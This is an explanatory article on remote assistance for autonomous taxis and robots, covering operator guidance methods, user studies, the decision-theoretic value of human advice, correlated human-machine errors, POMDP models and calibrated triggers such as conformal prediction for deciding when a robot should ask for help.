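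With trajectory guidance, the operator specifies both the path and the speed along it, and the car only has to follow. Majstorović and colleagues count this as remote driving because the operator takes over perception and all of the planning. A trajectory can therefore lead the car through a false obstacle, but it can also lead the car into a real one unless the designers add a separate collision check. Some designs reduce this risk by keeping each instruction short. In one, the operator sends segments of a few metres, and the car stops at the end of each unless another has arrived. In another, every movement of a steering wheel or pedal produces a new trajectory that ends in a standstill.

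The most hands-on kind of instruction is direct control, in which the operator watches the video and sends steering and speed commands that the car carries out. The operator's performance therefore depends heavily on network delay and stability. In shared control, the operator also uses a wheel and pedals, but the car overrides commands that its software classifies as unsafe.

Both forms of remote driving suit scenes that change from moment to moment, such as a left turn through traffic, because the operator can change the plan while the car is moving. But shared control relies on the car's perception to decide what is unsafe. In the rain scene, the operator would press the accelerator and the software would brake for the bag. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the operator would need a way to overrule the car's perception while driving.

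### How the methods compare

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 help compare the methods, using simulations and mock-ups. They mostly measure usability, and none measures safety on real roads.

Brecht and colleagues held a workshop in Munich with eight experts from research and industry. The experts watched simulated videos of five stalls and considered six methods for resolving each one. They rated the methods on speed, mental demand, controllability, sensitivity to a poor connection and the risk created by an operator's mistake. They then ranked the methods for each stall, with 1 as the best:

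| Method | False obstacle in bad weather | Unmapped roadworks | Badly parked vehicle at a junction | Parked vehicle beside a solid line | Left turn through traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception correction | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Collaborative planning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Waypoints | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trajectory | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Shared control | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Direct control | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

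Perception correction and shared control had nearly opposite rankings. Perception correction ranked first wherever the operator could fix the stall by changing one fact or limit, and last where the operator had to find a way through a complicated scene. Half the experts thought it could not resolve the left turn at all, because it was unclear what needed correcting. Shared control ranked last for the false obstacle, which is the closest of the five scenarios to the rain scene.

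Shared control ranked first overall because it could handle the widest range of stalls, and perception correction and collaborative planning tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend that a complete system include all three. This is sensible given the table, but the evidence for any particular rank is weak because it comes from the opinions of eight people who saw the methods only as diagrams.

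Two of the workshop's conclusions need care. The experts rated perception correction as the fastest method partly because they assumed the operator could disconnect after sending the correction. Under Feiler and Diermeyer's design, the operator has to keep watching until the car is past, which would use up some of the time saved. Brecht and colleagues also conclude that remote driving works better when low visibility would otherwise force the operator to make several decisions in a row. But if visibility is low because the car's cameras are wet, a remote driver has to rely on the same poor images.

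In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks using working versions of three methods: choosing among suggested paths, placing waypoints or drawing a line with the mouse. The participants were about 24 years old on average and had no experience of remote operation. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through.

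Choosing among suggested paths came out best:

| Measure | Choosing a path | Placing waypoints | Drawing a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 20 (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |

Participants resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw lines, and the gap was much wider when four cars needed help. Cars also strayed further from the middle of the lane with drawn lines and waypoints, by more than a third on average after adjusting for how far each car had got. Average workload across the methods rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

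The design of the task explains much of the gap. At the standard zoom, getting one car through took at least three chosen paths, seven waypoint inputs or ten drawn lines. With four cars, that meant a new path every ten seconds or a new line every three. Zooming out would have reduced the number of inputs, but drawing would still have been more work.

A bigger limitation is that the suggested paths always included a good one, so the experiment shows that people can communicate a route quickly when the software has already found it. In many stalls, the software has no acceptable route to suggest. Colley and colleagues recognise this and propose path choice as the normal method, with waypoints available when the suggestions are poor. Their participants also had a clear view from above and no network delay, so the results do not show how the methods compare when the sensors are degraded.

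Drawing a line in ROADS was also a lighter instruction than the trajectory guidance the Munich experts considered, because the simulated cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions. Colley and colleagues call it remote assistance for that reason. Trajectories came at or near the bottom in both studies, but the studies covered different systems.

Tener and Lanir tested their command menu with 14 experts. Twelve had operated unmanned ground vehicles or shuttles, and two had helped develop remote-operation systems. The prototype had 175 linked screens showing three situations: police blocking the road, a busy junction and an obstacle in the lane. The experts clicked through it during video calls and explained their choices aloud.

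All but one participant thought guiding a car with such commands was realistic and desirable. Participants gave the interface 2.78 overall for usability, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), close to the benchmark of 2.82 from earlier studies of other systems. The quality of the on-screen information scored somewhat worse than its benchmark, at 3.46 against 3.02.

Their comments are more useful than the scores. Several experts could not tell what "progress slowly" would do, and one asked whether the car would move a fixed distance or creep forward until told to stop. Another said that plotting a route creates "something static in a dynamic world". At the busy junction, four preferred a steering wheel and pedals, one because she might need to swerve for a motorcycle. Their preference matches the Munich ranking for the left turn, and it comes mostly from people with practical experience of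 the work.

The prototype could not show whether the commands would work in traffic. The other vehicles did not move in real time, so the experts could not judge their speed, and the screens included little for handling errors. Tener and Lanir also question whether commands would take less of the operator's time than remote driving, which is one of the main reasons for using them. An operator can press "bypass from left" in a second, but may then have to watch until the car finishes.

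## When an answer is worth the wait

An operator's answer is worth waiting for only if it might change what the machine does. The taxi behind the grey shape will stay where it is unless it learns something new, so an answer that leaves it there takes time without helping. The machine can use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to estimate an answer's likely value before asking.

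### The value of advice

The value of advice is the expected improvement in outcome from hearing an answer before acting, less the cost of getting it:

V = min_d R(d) − Σₐ P(a) · min_d R(d | a) − c

R(d) is the expected loss from decision d given the machine's current information, and R(d | a) is the expected loss after answer a. P(a) is the chance of that answer, and c is the loss from asking, which is mostly delay. The formula compares the best decision without advice with the best decision after each possible answer, averaged over the answers. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this difference, before subtracting c, the marginal value of information. They write about people who take advice from AI systems, but the mathematics also works when AI systems take advice from people.

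Suppose the taxi's software gives a 20% chance that the grey shape is a real obstacle. Driving into one costs 100, waiting for a crew costs 10, and driving on when the lane is clear costs nothing. These costs are invented, and only their ratios matter. The operator is right 95% of the time, whether or not the obstacle is real. The calculation is easiest to follow over a thousand such stops:

1. Without advice, driving on every time would hit 200 obstacles, at an average cost of 20 per stop. Waiting costs 10, so the taxi should wait.
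2. With advice, the operator says "clear" in 760 of the 800 harmless cases and, wrongly, in 10 of the 200 dangerous ones. That makes 770 answers of "clear", and the chance of an obstacle after one is 10 in 770, or 1.3%. Driving on then costs 1.3 on average, so the taxi should drive.
3. The other 230 answers are "obstacle", and 190 of them are right. Driving on would cost about 83 on average, so the taxi should wait.
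4. The total cost is 1,000 for the ten collisions and 2,300 for the 230 waits. That is 3.3 per stop, compared with 10 without advice.

Asking therefore reduces the loss by 6.7, so it is worthwhile if the delay adds less than that. If each minute in the lane adds 2, the taxi can wait just over three minutes for an answer.

With these costs, driving is better than waiting whenever the chance of an obstacle is below 10%. The chance starts at 20%, so an answer is useful only if it can bring the chance below 10%. When an operator who is right 70% of the time says "clear", the chance falls to 9.7%, just low enough to drive. If the operator is right less than about 69% of the time, the chance stays above 10% even after a "clear", so the taxi should wait whatever the operator says.

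| Operator's accuracy | Average cost if the taxi always obeys | Average cost if it weighs the answer | Gain before the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 12.4 | 10.0 | 0 |

A taxi that always obeys an operator who is right 60% of the time does worse than one that never asks. Over a thousand stops, it drives into 80 obstacles and waits 440 times, for an average penalty of 12.4 per stop.

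Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a wrong "clear" costs 90 more than the right answer would have, while a wrong "obstacle" costs only 10 more. An operator who never clears a real obstacle but reports one in 10% of harmless cases is right 92% of the time, with an average cost of 2.8. That is better than the 3.3 from the operator who is right 95% of the time.

The machine's own estimate matters too. Here is what the operator with 95% accuracy is worth at different starting points:

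| Chance of a real obstacle, before asking | Best average cost without advice | Best average cost with advice | Gain before the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Advice is worth most when driving and waiting look equally good to the taxi. It is worth nothing when the taxi estimates a 70% chance of an obstacle, because hearing "clear" would lower that estimate only to 11%, and the taxi would still wait.

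This is a problem when the software is confident in a false detection. If it reports a puddle as a solid object with 90% confidence, an answer of "clear" from the same operator lowers that confidence only to 32%. The taxi is right to ignore the answer if its confidence estimates are accurate, but they may be badly calibrated in the rain. Perception correction avoids this problem by letting the operator delete the detection, which in effect treats the operator as nearly certain to be right.

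### Good's theorem

Hearing an answer can seem harmless, since the machine can ignore it. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this idea, that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, where utility measures how good an outcome is. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of Good's proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

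The thousand stops show why the theorem holds. The operator's answers sort them into two groups, 770 "clear" and 230 "obstacle". A taxi that decides before hearing the answer has to take the same action in both groups. If it listens first, it can choose the best action for each group, and because it can still choose the same action for both, it can't do worse on average. As Ahmed and Salow write in *Don’t Look Now*, "the sum of the maxima exceeds the maximum of the sums", though the two can also be equal.

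The proof is valid, so when advice does harm, one of its premises must have failed:

1. The evidence is free. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, as well as money. A taxi in a live lane rarely meets this premise, and a correct answer that takes too long does harm for this reason.
2. Getting the evidence does not affect the facts on which the decision depends. This can fail if, for example, drivers behind the taxi start to overtake while it waits for permission to pull out.
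3. The agent has a correct model of how reliable the evidence is. Good's proof measures expected utility by the agent's own probabilities, so without this premise it promises a gain only by the agent's own reckoning. A taxi that credits an operator with 95% accuracy when the true figure is 60% expects an average cost of 3.3 and gets 12.4.
4. The agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and then takes the action with the best expected outcome. A taxi that obeys every answer breaks this premise even if it has a perfect record of how often the operator is wrong.

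Amin and colleagues describe the last two failures with an equation. For common measures of error, they show that the actual gain from advice equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. The marginal value can't be negative, because it assumes the best possible use of the advice, but the penalty can exceed it. The equation also works for the taxi that obeys the 60%-accurate operator, where the marginal value is 0 and the penalty is 2.4.

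Philosophers also dispute a less obvious premise, that the possible pieces of evidence do not overlap. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. Ahmed and Salow offer a counterexample with an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions. From a quick look, you can tell where the hand is to within one position on either side. If it points at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even.

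Suppose someone sells bets on "odd" and "even" for 60 cents each, and a winning bet pays a dollar. Before you look, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so you should refuse both. After you look, you think the wrong answer is two-thirds likely, so you buy the losing bet. This happens wherever the hand points, so you should refuse a free look.

The example works only if you don't know exactly what your evidence is. If you knew that you had learned only "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53. Some people will object that you can always tell what your evidence is. Ahmed and Salow answer that this is far from obvious, which is enough to make the theorem more than a platitude.

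This is not much of a problem for the taxi's software, which receives a plain "clear" or "obstacle" and can distinguish the two. It might apply to the operator, who sees a vague grey shape and may not be able to say exactly how much the picture shows. For machines that ask for help, the premises about cost, reliability and use of the answer cause far more problems.

### Errors that operator and machine share

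The premise about reliability is harder to meet than it looks, because a machine asks mostly about cases that are hard for it. Suppose an operator correctly judges 98% of sharp images and 68% of images blurred by rain. If 90% of the images are sharp and 10% are blurred, the operator's overall accuracy is 95%. But if the taxi asks only about the blurred ones, the operator's accuracy is 68%, which is just below the break-even point in the rain example, so the answers would be worth nothing to the taxi.

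People and machines have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, often because both rely on the same poor image. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this correlation with 1,200 pictures of things such as cars, bears and ovens, each distorted at four levels. 145 people and five neural networks classified the pictures, and the people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

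At the mildest distortion, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Nearly all the networks got some pictures wrong that every person got right, and the reverse was true of other pictures. So a person can add information even when looking at the same image as the software, and may help the software more than they would help another person. But human accuracy fell as the distortion increased. Even with the best method of combining their answers, a person and a network together were 93% accurate at the mildest level and 75% at the strongest.

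These correlations may not carry over to a modern robotaxi. The networks were older designs such as AlexNet and VGG-19, and the distortion was artificial. Water on a lens can hide the same detail from both the human and the network, which would probably make their errors more alike.

Even useful answers can do harm if the software treats shared evidence as new. The taxi's 20% estimate comes from a blurred video frame, and the operator may say "clear" based on the same frame. If the software combines the two as though they were independent, it counts the frame twice, and the combined estimate will be overconfident.

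Amin and colleagues study this mistake, known as correlation neglect, in a model where each party averages a set of clues about an unknown quantity. With the roles reversed, their overlap coefficient λ is the share of the operator's clues that the machine already has. They find that if λ is below one half, advice always helps, even when the machine double-counts. Above one half, it helps only if the operator's precision, a measure of how much the operator knows, is more than

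(2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_M)

Here τ₀ is the precision of the background knowledge and τ_M is the precision of the machine's own evidence. The threshold rises when there is more overlap or when the machine is better informed.

Suppose the background knowledge, the machine and the operator all have a precision of 1. By their formulas, the machine's average squared error is 0.50 without advice and 0.33 with advice if the operator's clues are all new. If 85% of the clues are shared, advice lowers the error only to 0.48 with ideal weighting, and raises it to 0.52 if the machine counts the shared clues twice. With that much overlap, a machine that double-counts should ignore the operator or, if the operator is better informed, hand over the decision completely.

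This model deals with estimates of a quantity and simple averages, so its exact thresholds don't apply to identifying a bag. But it does suggest that an operator needs information the car hasn't already used. That might be earlier video, the view from another vehicle, or the knowledge that people often drop bags outside a particular supermarket.

### When two judges beat the better one

It is possible to state how much two imperfect judges gain by pooling their evidence. Steyvers and colleagues give each judge an ability score, which is the typical gap between its score for the right label and its scores for wrong ones, relative to the size of its random error. Let s be the ability of the stronger judge, w the ability of the weaker one and ρ the correlation between their errors. If the random errors are equally large and the combination is the best possible, the pair's joint ability r follows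 from their formula:

r² = (s² + w² − 2ρsw) / (1 − ρ²)

Subtracting s² gives the improvement over the stronger judge alone:

r² − s² = (w − ρs)² / (1 − ρ²)

The right-hand side is a square divided by a positive number, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ = w/s. Two imperfect judges together therefore do better than the better one alone, unless the correlation between their errors equals the ratio of their abilities.

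If s is 2 and w is 1.6, the ratio of abilities is 0.8. Independent errors raise the joint ability from 2 to 2.56. A correlation of 0.4 raises it to 2.18, a correlation of 0.7 raises it to only 2.02, and a correlation of 0.8 gives no gain. Above 0.8 there is a gain in theory, but only because the best combination then counts the weaker judge's score in reverse, to estimate the shared error and subtract it. Few engineers would want an operator's "clear" to count as evidence of concrete, so in practice the correlation needs to be below the ratio of abilities.

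The formula also assumes that both judges report how sure they are. In the picture experiment, combining labels alone gave 64% accuracy at the strongest distortion. Adding the people's confidence ratings raised it to 69%, and adding the networks' scores and a correction for each judge's typical mistakes raised it to 75%. An interface that accepts only "yes" or "no" discards some of this information.

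Simpler rules for combining judgments have stricter limits. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) analyses systems whose error rate is an average of the two judges' error rates. Such a system can't beat both judges if one of them is better on every kind of case, or if it weights them the same way on every kind of case. These limits apply to a taxi that just chooses between its own judgment and the operator's. It gains only if the operator is better at some kinds of case and the taxi can tell which ones.

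Knowing that each judge is well calibrated is not enough either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate judge, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. This is because the two probabilities alone do not show how the judges' errors are related.

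Peng and colleagues do find one arrangement with guarantees, in which one judge corrects only the other's obvious errors. Remote assistance can work like this if operators overrule the software only when the picture plainly shows what the object is.

Companies could check how much their operators add. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a measure of how much human decisions could improve on the information already in an AI's predictions. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a method that learns the correlation between human and machine judgments from data. Both need records of what the software predicted, what the person said, and what turned out to be true.

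### Asking in the middle of a task

The taxi in the rain example makes one decision, but a robot usually makes a long series of them, and an answer now may be useful several steps later. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent acts without seeing the state of the world directly. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, survey its uses. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state, and updates it after taking action a and receiving observation o:

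b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum allows for changes in the world since the last step, such as the wind moving the bag. The term before it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent then chooses the action with the highest total of immediate and expected future reward. Asking a question is an action with a small penalty, and its only benefit is a better belief. The agent can compare it with other ways of finding out, such as slowing down to see what other drivers do.

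Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle. An agent must choose between two doors, one hiding a treasure worth 10 points and the other a tiger that takes away 100. Listening takes away 1 point and gives the tiger's correct position 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report loses 6.5 points on average, but after two reports that agree, the agent is 97% sure and gains about 6.7. The first report isn't enough to justify opening a door, but it is still worth getting because a second may follow. A calculation limited to one step ahead would leave out that benefit.

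In the earliest of these models to include a helper, the helper is perfect. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) describes an agent that observes nothing by itself. At every step, it either acts or consults an "oracle", which reveals the exact state at a fixed cost. In the rain example, an oracle would cut the average cost from 10 to 2, so consulting it would be worthwhile if the fixed cost were below 8.

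Real people are often busy and sometimes wrong. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) replaces the oracle with office workers whom a lost robot can ask where it is. Each worker has a location, a penalty for interrupting them, an availability α and an accuracy η. The robot gets no answer with probability 1 − α, a correct answer with probability αη and a wrong one with probability α(1 − η). The researchers tested the model on a map of their own building, with availability figures from a study of 78 offices, and it chose a longer route past more people who were likely to be in.

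They also point out that a robot can average out a noisy sensor's random errors by taking more readings, but a person who is asked the same question again will give the same answer. The trick of listening twice for the tiger would therefore fail with a single operator. A second operator would help somewhat, but if the two operators' errors are as correlated as those in the picture experiment, the second would help less than one whose errors were independent.

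The robot can estimate each person's availability and accuracy as it works. In a simulation with two helpers who answered 70% and 40% of the time, it estimated these rates at 67% and 41%. But it needed between 1,000 and 2,000 runs, and some error may remain because a lost robot can't be sure which person failed to answer. The model also assigns no penalty to an unanswered question, because nobody was disturbed. That makes sense for a robot in a corridor, but not for a taxi that blocks a lane while it waits.

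An operator may also send an instruction instead of a fact. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* treats a suggested action as another observation. The agent assumes the operator is trying to help, works out which states would make the suggestion sensible, and shifts its belief towards them. The taxi can then treat "Pass on the left" as evidence that the left is clear and weigh it against its sensor data, instead of simply obeying.

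### HARPS

Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *HARPS*, built a richer model and tested it with people. In their simulation, a drone searches an area one kilometre square for a moving target while a person watches through cameras placed around the landscape. The person can sketch and label a region on a map, such as a farm, and the drone can then ask whether the target is north of it. The drone earns 100 points for a capture and loses 1 for each question. The model describes the person with two fixed numbers: the availability ξ, the chance of a reply, and the accuracy η.

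The researchers first simulated the helper as well, with availability and accuracy both set to 90%. The drone caught the target within ten minutes in 82% of 250 runs, compared with 63% without help. They then varied the helper's true accuracy and the accuracy the drone assumed. Helpers with 50% accuracy brought no significant gain, but those with 30% accuracy could still be useful, because a drone set to expect mostly wrong answers can treat them as evidence for the opposite. Overall, underestimating the helper's accuracy was slightly better than overestimating it.

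Burks and colleagues report that no simulated helper made the drone perform significantly worse than it did alone. But each combination of true and assumed accuracy had only 50 runs, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed moderate harm.

In the main study, 36 people each helped the drone in three ways, with up to 15 minutes for each search:

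| Kind of help | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| None (40 runs) | 47.5% |
| Answering the drone's questions | 77.8% |
| Volunteering information | 88.9% |
| Both | 97.2% |

The improvement is large, but the people had seven camera views that the drone lacked, so the study can't separate the value of human judgment from the value of the extra views. The taxi's operator usually has only the taxi's own cameras. The extra views also make it reasonable for HARPS to treat the person's errors and the drone's as independent. If the taxi and its operator relied on the same blurred image, treating their errors as independent would count the same evidence twice.

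The weakest part of the model is its fixed accuracy. HARPS assumes that the drone knows η in advance and that η stays the same for every question. It also treats every wrong answer as equally likely, so a person who means "east" is as likely to say "west" as "northeast". The participants did not fit these assumptions. One gave a wrong location that still drew the drone close enough for further questions to lead it to the target. Another deliberately gave false information to steer the drone away from a town it kept returning to. More accurate people tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation in their average times.

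People also varied widely in how many of the drone's questions they answered, with an average of 57%. Some said it was hard to notice that the drone had asked anything. Answering more questions was not clearly linked to better results.

Assuming a fixed accuracy for the operator would mislead the taxi's software on blurred images, where accuracy matters most. The operator is right on 98% of sharp images but only 68% of blurred ones. Using the overall figure of 95%, the software would drive on after every "clear" and calculate an average penalty of 3.3. On blurred images the true average would be 10.3, slightly more than if the taxi had waited for a crew without asking, and the delay from asking would add to that.

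A better model would let η depend on the rain, the state of the lens and the type of question. It would also let the operator answer "I can't tell", as participants in HARPS could. Estimating those figures would take many records of answers given in bad weather, each paired with what was really in the lane. Crews sent to stranded taxis could supply some of those records by noting what they found.

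## When to ask and when to step in

To work out whether an answer is worth the wait, a machine needs figures it rarely has when it is in trouble, such as how often operators are right about blurred images. Engineers therefore usually give it a simpler rule, called a trigger, that sends a help request when some measurement crosses a threshold. Most triggers are based on how badly the machine is doing on its own, but a sensible request also depends on how much a person could improve the result.

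### Being in trouble and being easy to help

Researchers have long had separate names for how a robot's performance falls while nobody attends to it and how it rises once a person starts to help. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) calls the first "neglect tolerance" and the second "interaction efficiency".

Suppose a robot is exploring a tunnel, and the table shows how many square metres it would cover in the next minute. The numbers are invented.

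| Situation | Alone | With help | Gain from help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at a dead end, with an open side tunnel on the map | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Stuck, with mud over every sensor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving along an open tunnel | 12 | 13 | 1 |

If interrupting the operator counts as a loss of 3 square metres, the robot should ask for help only at the dead end. If it asked based only on lack of progress, it would also ask when mud covers its sensors and the operator can see no more than it can. If it decided based only on how well things go after people step in, it would ask in the open tunnel, where it would have done nearly as well alone.

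Likewise, a taxi with water over its lenses should ask for a crew, not for advice.

### Timers and confidence thresholds

The simplest trigger is a timer, such as the 25-second one in the manhole simulation. It is easy to build and explain, but it can't send a request until the system has lost that time. A shorter timer sends more needless requests. A timer also measures only lack of progress, so it can't distinguish the dead end from the muddy sensors.

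A confidence threshold can let the software ask for help before the machine stops, whenever its confidence in its best option falls below, say, 0.8. This is quick, but it requires the confidence scores to match how often the software is right. Suppose the software reports a confidence of 0.9 on every image, but is right about 90% of the time on sharp images and only 60% on blurred ones. It would never ask for help, even though it would get about 40 of every 100 blurred images wrong.

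Degraded sensing makes the software likely to be wrong but too confident to ask for help, because it computes its confidence from the same input that misled it. A car that misreads a concrete block as spray therefore doesn't ask for help when it most needs it. A timer doesn't depend on confidence, but it catches the mistake only if the mistake stops the car.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from a record of past mistakes. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced it in a system called KnowNo, to decide when a robot that plans with a large language model should ask for help. Their standard example is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

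The method works as follows:

1. The researchers collect a calibration set of N situations and label the correct action in each. They used 400.
2. In each situation, the language model lists four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
3. For each situation, the researchers compute 1 minus the score of the correct option. This number is large when the model gave the right answer little credit.
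4. They sort the 400 numbers and choose a tolerable failure rate ε. The cut-off q is the number in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With ε at 15%, that is position 341.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.7, so the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.3. If "plastic bowl" scores 0.55 and "metal bowl" 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, it puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

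The guarantee comes from a simple piece of counting. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it does, the correct option is among those the robot keeps. In symbols, with C(x) as the options kept in situation x and y as the correct one:

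P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

This guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new situations. Ren and colleagues adjust the cut-off slightly so that, with 99% probability, it also holds for the particular set they collected. For multi-step tasks, they calibrate on the lowest score that any correct action received along the way.

The guarantee doesn't require good scores. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list, the robot still planned correctly 87% of the time against a target of 85%. But it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model, so bad scores take up more of the operator's time. KnowNo reduced requests by 10–24% compared with simpler ways of setting the threshold.

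What the guarantee does require is harder to arrange on a road:

- The new situation has to come from the same distribution as the calibration set.
- The description of the scene has to be correct. KnowNo's language model works from text, and if the text says "spray" when there is concrete ahead, "drive on" may be the only option left.
- The person has to choose correctly whenever the robot asks.
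- The robot has to be able to carry out the chosen action. In a test in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

The 85% target is also an average. If a tenth of a taxi's situations involve blurred images, the taxi could meet the target with a success rate of 90% in the sharp cases and only 40% in the blurred ones.

When conditions change, the guarantee weakens by no more than a calculable amount. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for a method that decides when to stop a long calculation. The guaranteed success rate falls from 1 − ε to 1 − ε − ρ, where ρ is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. By the same reasoning, if a downpour puts the new conditions at a distance of 0.3,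 a robot's guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to 55%, though its true success rate may be higher.

One remedy is to assume a limit on how far conditions will drift and widen the margins to match, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes for control systems. With wider margins, KnowNo would keep more options and ask more questions. The assumed limit also has to be right, and engineers are most likely to set it too low for weather they haven't tested.

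The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the assumption of a common source is less plausible when a machine makes a series of decisions, because each decision affects the situations it faces next. KnowNo partly addresses this by calibrating whole sequences.

### Deciding what kind of help to ask for

KnowNo assumes that the robot's only problem is choosing among actions it can perform. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that assumption. Their robot arm generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned model and describes the results in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then scores the descriptions against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". Conformal prediction decides which options to keep:

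- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks a question, such as whether the person meant the left or the right.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the movement, and later learns from the correction.

This brings the trigger closer to measuring what a person could contribute. Answering a question takes little effort but doesn't help a robot that can't do the task. Taking over requires a lot of effort, which is wasted when one word would do. Yuan and colleagues found that an uncalibrated model would often choose a faulty movement when it should have rejected every option. They report a 30% improvement over uncalibrated methods when instructions were ambiguous. Similarly, the taxi could ask an operator about an odd shape but send for a crew when its lens is covered, though it would still have to recognise the covered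 lens.

### Triggers that learn from failures

Conformal methods work less well when a robot's errors build up gradually. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, studied a robot arm in a toy kitchen, controlled by a model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. Such an arm may drift slowly away from a carrot without making any single wrong choice. They trained a small network to track how the model's uncertainty changed over time and predict when the arm needed help. An expert had labelled every step of 160 runs, marking the steps where the movement did not advance the task.

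The trained network was compared with conformal triggers designed to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. Under the conditions used for calibration, one of these triggers caught 82% of such steps, meeting that target. But only about a third of its requests were justified, and its overall accuracy was 48%. The target doesn't limit false alarms, so a trigger can meet it by asking nearly all the time. The trained network caught 78% of the steps that needed help, with 80% of its requests justified and an overall accuracy of 89%.

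When the researchers moved the objects or added new ones, every method got worse. The conformal guarantee no longer applied, and accuracy was close to chance. The network trained on expert labels declined the least.

They also trained a version that knew only whether each run had succeeded or failed, which is much cheaper to record. A comparison of the timing shows what each trigger gives up:

| Trigger | Step of the first request, in failed runs | Requests per failed run | Needless requests per successful run |
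|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on expert labels | 5.6 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| Conformal prediction | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| Network trained on outcomes only | 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.12 |

The trigger that fires earliest also causes the most interruptions. The best choice depends on the consequences of a late request, which are much worse for a taxi in a live traffic lane than for a robot arm beside a toy sink. All three triggers predict only that the robot is failing, not whether a person could help.

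### The CSIRO alert study

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, trained a network to decide when an exploring robot should alert its operator. The operator can then redirect the robot by placing a waypoint on a map. The network uses the robot's recent movement, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. Two parts of the network predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot will make by itself and how much it will make if a person steps in. A third part uses the same information to choose between alerting the operator and carrying on.

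The training data came from 134 simulated episodes in tunnels with narrow passages, dead ends and rough ground. The software used reinforcement learning to find the choices that bring the most reward. It received a large reward for an alert if a person then intervened and the robot explored new areas, and a small penalty if nobody responded and the robot got moving anyway.

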